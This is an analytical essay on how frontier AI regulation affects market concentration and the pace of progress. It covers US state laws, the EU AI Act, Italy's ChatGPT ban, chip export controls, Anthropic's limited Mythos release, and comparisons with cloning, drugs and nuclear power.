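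The market was concentrated too, though the leader changed. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Two years earlier OpenAI had 50 per cent and Anthropic 12 per cent. The 2025 shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,770, and American merger guidelines count anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so its figures should be treated with some caution.

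Anthropic and OpenAI led on benchmarks at the end of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and the research group Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. High spending alone isn't enough to match them. Meta planned to spend well over $100 billion on data centres and other investment in 2026, yet its Muse Wonder scored 44 on a similar index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, where Fable 5.2 scored 65.

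Frontier AI rules can explain very little of this, because they are so recent and no American or European statute requires a company to get approval before releasing a frontier model.

### Falling prices and open-weight models

Older AI capabilities spread quickly even while only a few companies have the newest ones. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs a company $1 million in AI fees this year would cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. A start-up therefore has many suppliers to choose from if last year's capabilities are enough, but only two or three if it needs the newest.

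Open-weight models put pressure on those suppliers. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average, and the leading open-weight models now come from China. But businesses use them less than that gap would suggest. Menlo put their share of business use at 11 per cent in 2025, down from 19 per cent a year earlier. Open-weight models probably do more to hold down the leaders' prices than to take their customers, because a company that could switch to a free model can negotiate a lower price without switching.

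### Three state laws with the same thresholds

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as a company that trains such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A developer that passes only the computing threshold still has to publish basic information about its model, according to Lawfare.

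Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The states differ mainly on deadlines, audits and fines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
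| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that New York lets its regulators write detailed rules, while California's definitions change only if the legislature acts. Illinois developers will also pay fees and assessments to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

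One minor Illinois provision could affect competition. According to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), the state's emergency agency may publish a list of large developers that comply. A cautious hospital or bank might treat that list as a seal of approval, but even a careful small developer couldn't get on it because it covers only large ones.

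### How lobbying narrowed the laws

All three laws cover fewer companies than some early drafts would have. SB 53's sponsors responded to opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust definitions, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reports that New York's bill originally covered any developer that spent more than $100 million a year on computing.

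IBM and Meta, both large companies, had argued that the New York bill would place unworkable burdens on small developers, PYMNTS reported. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million on training. The eventual switch from a test based on computing costs to one based on revenue helped well-funded start-ups that had no sales. Safe Superintelligence, a research start-up, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. The cost test could have brought it under the full set of duties, but the revenue test leaves it with light ones until it has customers. The change therefore helps new companies rather than entrenching established ones, but it also means that a company with little revenue could build a very dangerous model and have to give the public only a short description of it.

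Open-source developers also persuaded California lawmakers to amend bills that assumed one company controls a product from start to finish, according to *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026). Slater adds that such lobbying takes legal and technical expertise. Unlike a large company with lobbyists on staff, a volunteer project has to find someone with the time to do this work.

The small number of experts gives companies a subtler route to influence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists a contributor who now works at Anthropic, an adviser now at OpenAI and another contributor now at the California agency that receives incident reports. The guide describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy, and treats which companies to cover as an open question. These job moves fit Dave Karpf's worry that almost everyone qualified to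 supervise the companies might work for one, though they don't prove regulatory capture.

### Which companies the state laws cover

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly who is covered, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, relied on Epoch AI's estimates, which in May 2026 put three models above the threshold of 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. By that count, the laws would reach only xAI and OpenAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number at five to eight companies, although it also states that no existing model has passed the threshold. The higher count is probably closer, since Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests it considers itself covered.

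More developers will pass the computing threshold as chips improve. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue condition will exempt many of their developers from the full duties, but the threshold could eventually cover companies well behind the leaders it covers now.

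The laws' effects are hard to detect because they mostly require what the leading companies already did. CSIS observes that the heaviest state proposals failed, while those closer to industry practice passed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, 16 months before California made publication compulsory. According to AEI, one benefit of the laws is that they hold developers to safety commitments. A company that was already keeping its promise now faces a different penalty if it breaks that promise later.

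A company that was doing less might have to change more. CSIS quotes a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing the other four with these three before and after 2026, but they would have no untreated group, because the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use.

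California's light requirements may soon become stricter. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September the governor ordered state agencies to recommend policies on compulsory outside verification, embedded auditors and kill switches. If these become law, SB 53's mild first year will be a poor guide to how California's rules affect developers later.

### What compliance costs

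The few available estimates come from interested parties or rest on rough methods. The venture capital firm a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that many state AI bills burden even small developers with no ties to the state. The firm invests in AI start-ups and campaigns against such bills. Frazier's *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026) reports that start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them the burden, and urges lawmakers to look at what companies experience. An exempt start-up may still pay a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt, or have customers who want the same documents OpenAI provides. These costs are plausible but should be far smaller than those of full compliance.

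In 2025, Will Rinehart of AEI gave several leading chatbots the RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature, and asked how many hours compliance would take. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, roughly the work of one full-time employee, and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million.

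Chatbots aren't a reliable source for this, and the figure leaves out Illinois's audits. But even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be about 1 per cent of revenue. French firms near 50 employees faced the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, and many stopped growing to avoid it. A frontier developer has much less reason to hold its revenue below $500 million.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

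The EU's AI Act also covers smaller models. CSIS describes two levels of duty. The developer of a general-purpose model trained with at least 10^23 operations must provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. At 10^25 operations, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The AI Office can apply the stricter level to smaller models if it considers them dangerous enough.

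In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that about 15 models had used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, in addition to the three above 10^26. The European rules therefore put about six times as many models in their strictest category as the American state laws could cover. The European rules also have no revenue threshold, so a start-up with a large model and few customers has the full set of duties. If frontier AI rules entrench incumbents, the effect should show up in Europe before California.

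The maximum fines differ even more. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and up to $1.5 billion under the European rules, which allow fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

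The code calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models, but CSIS notes that a company may skip it if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exception saves money, but an established developer with a series of tested models can use it more easily than a newcomer releasing its first model.

Opponents of the Act still quote forecasts made in 2021 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, which predicted that it would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. The think tank took a 17 per cent overhead from a study for the Commission and applied it to AI spending in general. The study's researchers answered that the overhead applied only to high-risk systems, which they put at about a tenth of the total, and only to companies that had none of the required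 procedures in place. Correcting for the first point alone cuts €31 billion to about €3 billion. Neither figure includes the duties on general-purpose models, which EU legislators added after the Commission's proposal.

In 2022 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, and its partners asked 113 European AI start-ups what effects they expected from the EU's draft AI Act. Half expected it to slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16 per cent were considering giving up AI or moving outside the EU. A third thought their systems would count as high-risk, although the Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent to qualify, so some of the fear probably came from misreading the draft. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. Mistral signed the code of practice the same month, so it evidently wasn't asking for a pause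 because it couldn't comply.

Few effects of AI rules on developers have been measured. The closest evidence comes from GovAI, which counted model releases and found no strong sign that the AI Act had delayed any before enforcement began in August 2026. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk uses, so there is even less to measure. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties on general-purpose models started to apply, but we can't tell from one company's success how many others never found funding.

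### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

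Italy's ChatGPT ban affected Italians but not their neighbours, so a difference-in-differences study could estimate its effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and publishing code. In the days before the ban, Italian programmers worked at about the same pace as those in other European countries. Their output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Activities that ChatGPT can't help with hardly changed, which makes it more likely that the ban caused the fall.

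Italians also searched more for ways around internet blocks and made more use of Tor, software that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that programmers quickly evaded the ban but lost working time doing so.

Losing a four-month-old tool is unlikely to have halved output, especially since GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, stayed available. Programmers publish finished software only occasionally, so a few missing releases over two days can produce a large percentage change.

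The two economists' follow-up paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found different results. It covers over 36,000 GitHub users and measures the quality of their code as well as the quantity. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers did more and better work in the short term, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

*Beyond Code* (2025) reports a different result for beginners. It uses weekly data on 88,022 users to compare Italy with France and Portugal, both when ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy and when it returned. Access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4 per cent, and inexperienced programmers gained most. The three studies use different periods and measures of output, and Italians who evaded the ban complicate the results of all three. The studies agree only that the ban disrupted some programmers' work.

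The episode is evidence that a regulator can change a product, since OpenAI altered ChatGPT to return to one medium-sized market. It doesn't show what a restriction on development would do, because OpenAI's engineers kept building models throughout April and no Italian competitor could have caught up in four weeks.

### Chip export controls and Chinese developers

American limits on chip sales are the strictest rules any large group of frontier developers has faced, though their purpose is to slow a rival country. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800, which calculated as fast as the banned H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Chinese companies could buy it legally until the United States barred those sales too a year later.

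The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these H800s. To cope with the chips' limits, according to its December 2024 report, its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the flow of data between chips. They also designed the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each piece of text, and did much of the arithmetic at lower precision. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek put its cost at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

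The reserved processing units are good evidence that the controls changed Chinese methods, because engineers with faster connections would have had less need for them. The evidence is weaker for the wider claim that the controls forced China to become efficient. American developers were cutting costs in the same years without a shortage, and Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. V3 doesn't show that the controls failed either, since DeepSeek used chips that the first version of the rules had allowed.

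Chinese developers say the shortage of advanced chips slows them down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on those chips and that money had never been the problem. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. A month later Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20 per cent. He said that serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

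The gap between American and Chinese models has not widened steadily, however. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The export controls may also have given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, though switching has been difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into technical failures and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

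The seven-month gap doesn't show what effect the controls had, because there is no earlier gap to compare it with. Washington imposed them less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so almost all of the competition has taken place under them. The rules also kept changing. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H800, to approved Chinese customers. Beijing had been discouraging its companies from buying some of the American chips they could still get, so some of the shortage was China's own choice. Smuggling and rented foreign data centres reduced the shortage by an unknown amount. The controls most likely slowed Chinese developers somewhat and pushed them towards methods that save computing power, but nobody has a credible estimate of the delay in months.

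### Claude Mythos Preview and access without a law

A company's own safety decision can concentrate access to a model as much as a rule can. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Under Project Glasswing, they could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems.

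Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in every major operating system. The security argument for restricting it is that repairs take time. If the model can find a flaw in a day but the software's maker needs 60 days to fix it and distribute the repair, releasing the model to everyone at once gives attackers about 60 days to exploit the flaw. Giving the maker access 60 days early would let it distribute the repair before attackers could use the model to find the flaw. For the same reason, security researchers have long told companies about flaws and waited, often 90 days, before publishing them.

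The value of the head start depends on how far the model was ahead of others. In a June review, Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell how much better it was at finding them. If attackers could already find the same flaws with other tools, the restriction protected people less than Anthropic suggested, although exploiting a flaw is often harder than finding it.

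The restriction lasted nine weeks for most customers, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. This was a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. During the nine weeks, the chosen partners could repair their systems with a tool that a regional hospital or a small software company could not buy. Many smaller organisations still benefited, because they run software made by the partners. A company whose product competed with a partner's was worse off, because it had to wait while its rival's product became safer.

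Market shares probably changed little in nine weeks. The concentration of decision-making power was more serious, because one company decided who could use the best available tool to defend themselves. Anthropic's own staff could use the model throughout, which is what Jeremy Howard had predicted would happen under laws that restrict release but not development. No law was involved in April, so critics can't blame regulation for this case, which also shows that the absence of regulation doesn't guarantee protection against concentration.

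CSIS reports that the release led the White House to consider compulsory review before settling on June's voluntary scheme. It also reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a federal centre test their models before release. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says the American debate changed remarkably after the Mythos announcement, following months in which officials had dismissed national security worries about AI.

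Developers can restrict a model's release without making access invitation-only. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, and planned to admit thousands of individual defenders who could verify their identity. This approach gives more people access but also makes it easier for an attacker with false identity documents to get in. In April, a hospital that Anthropic had left out had no published criteria to meet and nobody independent to appeal to. Under either approach, a law could require developers to publish their admission criteria and explain refusals.

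## Which past technologies frontier AI resembles

Because rules on frontier AI are so new, both sides argue mainly from older technologies. Campaigners for a ban cite human cloning, while critics of pre-deployment approval cite drugs and nuclear power. Each side can find real support in its examples, so much of the dispute is about which of these technologies AI resembles.

The choice of analogy can influence which policies people favour. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI by Matthijs Maas, cites a 2011 experiment on descriptions of crime. People who read that crime was a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing than people who read that it was a "virus", though most people in both groups recommended it.

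### Technologies that people chose not to build

Maas has also collected technologies that people delayed or gave up. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from use. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. For centuries English investors ignored mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas has put the full list at about 160 candidates, many of which still need study.

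Some of these cases are weak evidence of restraint. It is hard to think of a target that would have needed Teller's bomb, so giving it up was a small sacrifice. Maas attributes the early decline of American electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries' short range is a simpler explanation. He accepts that governments often dropped a technology because it looked unworkable or too expensive, and finds only a few cases where they acted out of genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion.

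In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, lists technologies that seem to have a lot of economic value but have advanced far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. They include human cloning, nuclear power, genetically modified food, fracking and much medical research. For example, the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

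Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought" and that even minor obstacles can hold up a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939. That delay shows how slowly people can pursue an opportunity they haven't recognised, so it is less relevant to AI, which companies are already spending enormous sums to develop.

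AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies the strictest test, looking for people or organisations that could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researchers have investigated three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

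These figures measure value to society, which may be much more than anyone could have earned. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. A cooler planet would benefit everyone, so no company could charge for it, whereas a company that builds a better AI model can immediately sell subscriptions.

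### Why the historical record is misleading

People remember dangerous weapons and famous bans, but they usually forget technologies that nobody built. Suppose governments tried to restrain 100 technologies and succeeded with 40. If people today remember ten of the successes and 50 of the 60 failures, they will think restraint worked one time in six, when it worked two times in five. Maas thinks this selective memory makes people too pessimistic about restraining AI.

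A list of abandoned technologies leaves out the cases where restraint failed, so nobody can use it to calculate how often restraint works. Many of Maas's examples also involve the American and Soviet governments during the Cold War, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated cases. The lists do show that people sometimes give up a valuable technology, but a legislator can't use them to estimate how likely a particular AI rule is to succeed.

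### Six technologies compared

The table compares frontier AI with the main historical cases on the features that make a rule easier or harder to enforce. The entries are approximate.

| | Commercial and military value | Cost of entry | Visibility of violations | Substitutes | Capable actors | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small market, no clear military use | Modest, but needs rare skills | Low until a birth | IVF, donated eggs or sperm | A few laboratories | Slow: 17 years from Dolly to stem cells from a cloned human embryo |
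| Embryonic stem cells | Promising medicines, no clear military use | A university laboratory | High for misused grants, low for private work | Adult cells, and induced cells from 2007 | Laboratories in dozens of countries | Moderate: a substitute after nine years |
| Drugs | Very large market, little military use | Often over $1 billion per approved drug, counting failures | High for sales, lower for research | Often an older drug | Hundreds of companies | Slow: about a decade per drug |
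| Nuclear power | Large market, links to weapons | Billions of dollars per plant | High | Coal, gas, wind, solar | About 30 countries | Slow: often 5 to 15 years per plant |
| Genetic engineering | Large market, possible use in weapons | Low in a laboratory, over $100 million for a crop | Low in a laboratory, high for crops on sale | Conventional breeding, older medicines | Thousands of laboratories | Fast in laboratories, slow for crops |
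| Frontier AI | Very large for both | Billions of dollars | High for large sites, low for copied models | Few for the newest abilities, many for older ones | A handful of companies | Very fast: new leading models every few months |

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in its high cost and large sites. A data centre that uses one gigawatt of electricity costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though a developer can rent part of one. But AI changes much faster than nuclear power, and anyone can copy a finished model. Frontier AI resembles human cloning mainly in that few actors are capable of it. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the leading models in Epoch AI's database, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most of the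 field.

### Profit and military advantage

AI has far more revenue potential than cloning ever had, which makes restraint harder. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Maas finds that people gave up technologies more easily when the reward was distant and uncertain and there was no profitable product along the way, whereas AI companies sell each model while they build the next.

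Profit is a bigger obstacle to enforcing a ban than an approval rule, because companies that comply with an approval rule can still sell their products legally. Drug companies accept years of trials because skipping them would mean losing a very profitable legal market. Frontier AI developers also have a reason to comply, since they depend on customers, banks and chip suppliers that mostly obey the law.

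Military value is harder to deal with, because no regulator can fine a rival power. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, disputes the common assumption that each country will race whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

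In this example, your country values a future it leads at 100, a shared future at 70, a future its rival leads at 40, and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows the expected value to your country.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country waits | 63 | 16 |
| Your country rushes | 50 | 33 |

Your country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival rushes or waits. An agreement to wait could therefore hold as long as each government trusted the other to keep it. This depends on both governments taking the danger seriously. If your government put the risk from its own rush at 20 per cent instead of 50, rushing alone would have a payoff of 80, and your government would break the agreement.

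### What inspectors can see

A team could clone an embryo without outsiders noticing, but large AI data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks them with satellite images and building permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that 13 large American sites held about 15 per cent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide.

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) describes how a treaty could use this visibility. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, ban training above a set amount of computing power and check where new chips went. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt. He is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.

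Several researchers compare chips with uranium, which inspectors already track. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology and found that many recommend controlling hardware because software is hard to monitor. Chips are harder to detect than uranium, though, because they give off no radiation. AI Impacts adds that a nuclear plant's purpose becomes clear early in its construction, whereas a data centre training an AI model can look much like one updating a search engine.

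A frontier model also becomes much harder to detect once training ends. Barnett writes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Even if a developer deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to a foreign government that no copies remained.

A rule on AI may also need to work better than nuclear rules do. Two power plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a rule that stops half of them from being built prevents about half the waste. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, stopping most developers would not be enough.

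### How falling costs weaken enforcement

Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and inspectors can't find groups of fewer than 100. Developers could train the model undetected after a little over six years at the slower rate, or after 20 months at the faster one.

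Using an estimate close to the slower rate, Carlsmith calculates that a group with 1 per cent of the leaders' computing power would catch up with a paused frontier in about four and a half years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers need chips for their experiments. He thinks a large coalition of governments could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous development for at least a few years, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades.

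Falling costs weaken a permanent ban on an AI ability more than they weaken a rule for the newest models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, so a regulator could not keep last year's abilities scarce. But the leading developers keep spending more to stay ahead, and Anthropic's computing costs, for example, are growing about fourfold a year. A regulator could therefore continue to supervise whichever developers are at the frontier.

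### AI that speeds up AI research

Regulators of earlier technologies had years to correct their mistakes. The NIH took about five years to loosen most of its gene-splicing guidelines, and the FDA took 30 years after the 1962 law to start accepting early signs of benefit for some serious diseases. If a new generation of AI models appears every six months, a regulator that takes three years to fix a bad rule will have applied it to six generations. If AI doubles the speed of AI research, the rule will have applied to 12 generations.

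Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because they may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and recommends tracking chips now even if governments never use the information to stop anyone. He notes that restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less once AI could do the research itself.

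The same speed is a reason not to write detailed rules early, because they may address the wrong danger and soon be out of date. An agency that could revise its rules quickly would reduce this problem but have more discretion to abuse. AI may help regulators as well as developers. Carlsmith expects it to improve the technology for monitoring chips, though that depends on regulators having access to good models.

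### What each comparison implies for pace and concentration

If AI resembled human cloning, a ban could stop one dangerous use without slowing other work or much affecting concentration of any kind. But demand for superintelligence would be strong, and what a ban on it forbids would be much harder to identify than human cloning.

The stem cell comparison suggests that progress would slow for a few years, then recover as other funders stepped in, with research becoming modestly more concentrated in rich institutions. It is a reasonable guide for university AI research but not for companies, which don't depend on grants.

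The comparison with drug regulation suggests that regulating AI would lead to fewer, better-tested products, and to a market and research more concentrated among companies that can afford the tests. A commenter on *What we've learned so far from our Technological Temptations project* thinks drugs are a better comparison than nuclear power because drug regulators supervise the research as well as the product. An AI model, like a drug, could be dangerous before its release.

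Carlsmith is less worried about concentration under this kind of rule. He notes that the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and that more than one company can still make them. This is a good reply to the fear that an approval agency would control the technology. It is less reassuring about market concentration, since Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners. However, the cost of developing an aircraft would keep most companies out even without certification.

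The history of nuclear power suggests that regulation could slow AI progress for decades. AI Impacts argues that restrictions on building plants also prevented engineers from learning to build them cheaply. AI developers can learn a lot by using their models internally, so limits on release would probably slow them less than limits on construction slowed the nuclear industry.

Efforts to control nuclear technology internationally suggest how regulating AI could concentrate decision-making power. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one study cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Carlsmith sees a similar difficulty with AI. Companies in one country can show their secrets to a neutral regulator, but governments would fear that an international regulator would leak those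 secrets to rivals. Countries might instead end up with a single joint project or one dominant country, either of which would concentrate research and decision-making power far more than a domestic approval law would.

The history of genetic engineering suggests a short pause, then looser rules as experiments ease the main fears, with market concentration growing later through patents and approval costs. AI could follow this path if developers could test for its dangers as cheaply as the NIH tested engineered bacteria in mice. Barnett thinks the science is far from providing such tests, because researchers still struggle to determine how risky a model is from its test results.

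The best comparison also changes over an AI model's life. Training is most like nuclear power, because it needs expensive sites that inspectors can find. A model that customers use through its developer's computers is more like a drug, since a regulator can order the company to withdraw it. Published weights are more like engineered bacteria that anyone can grow at home. A regulator following this logic would be strictest before the release of an open-weight model, yet those are the models that smaller companies most need to compete with the leaders.
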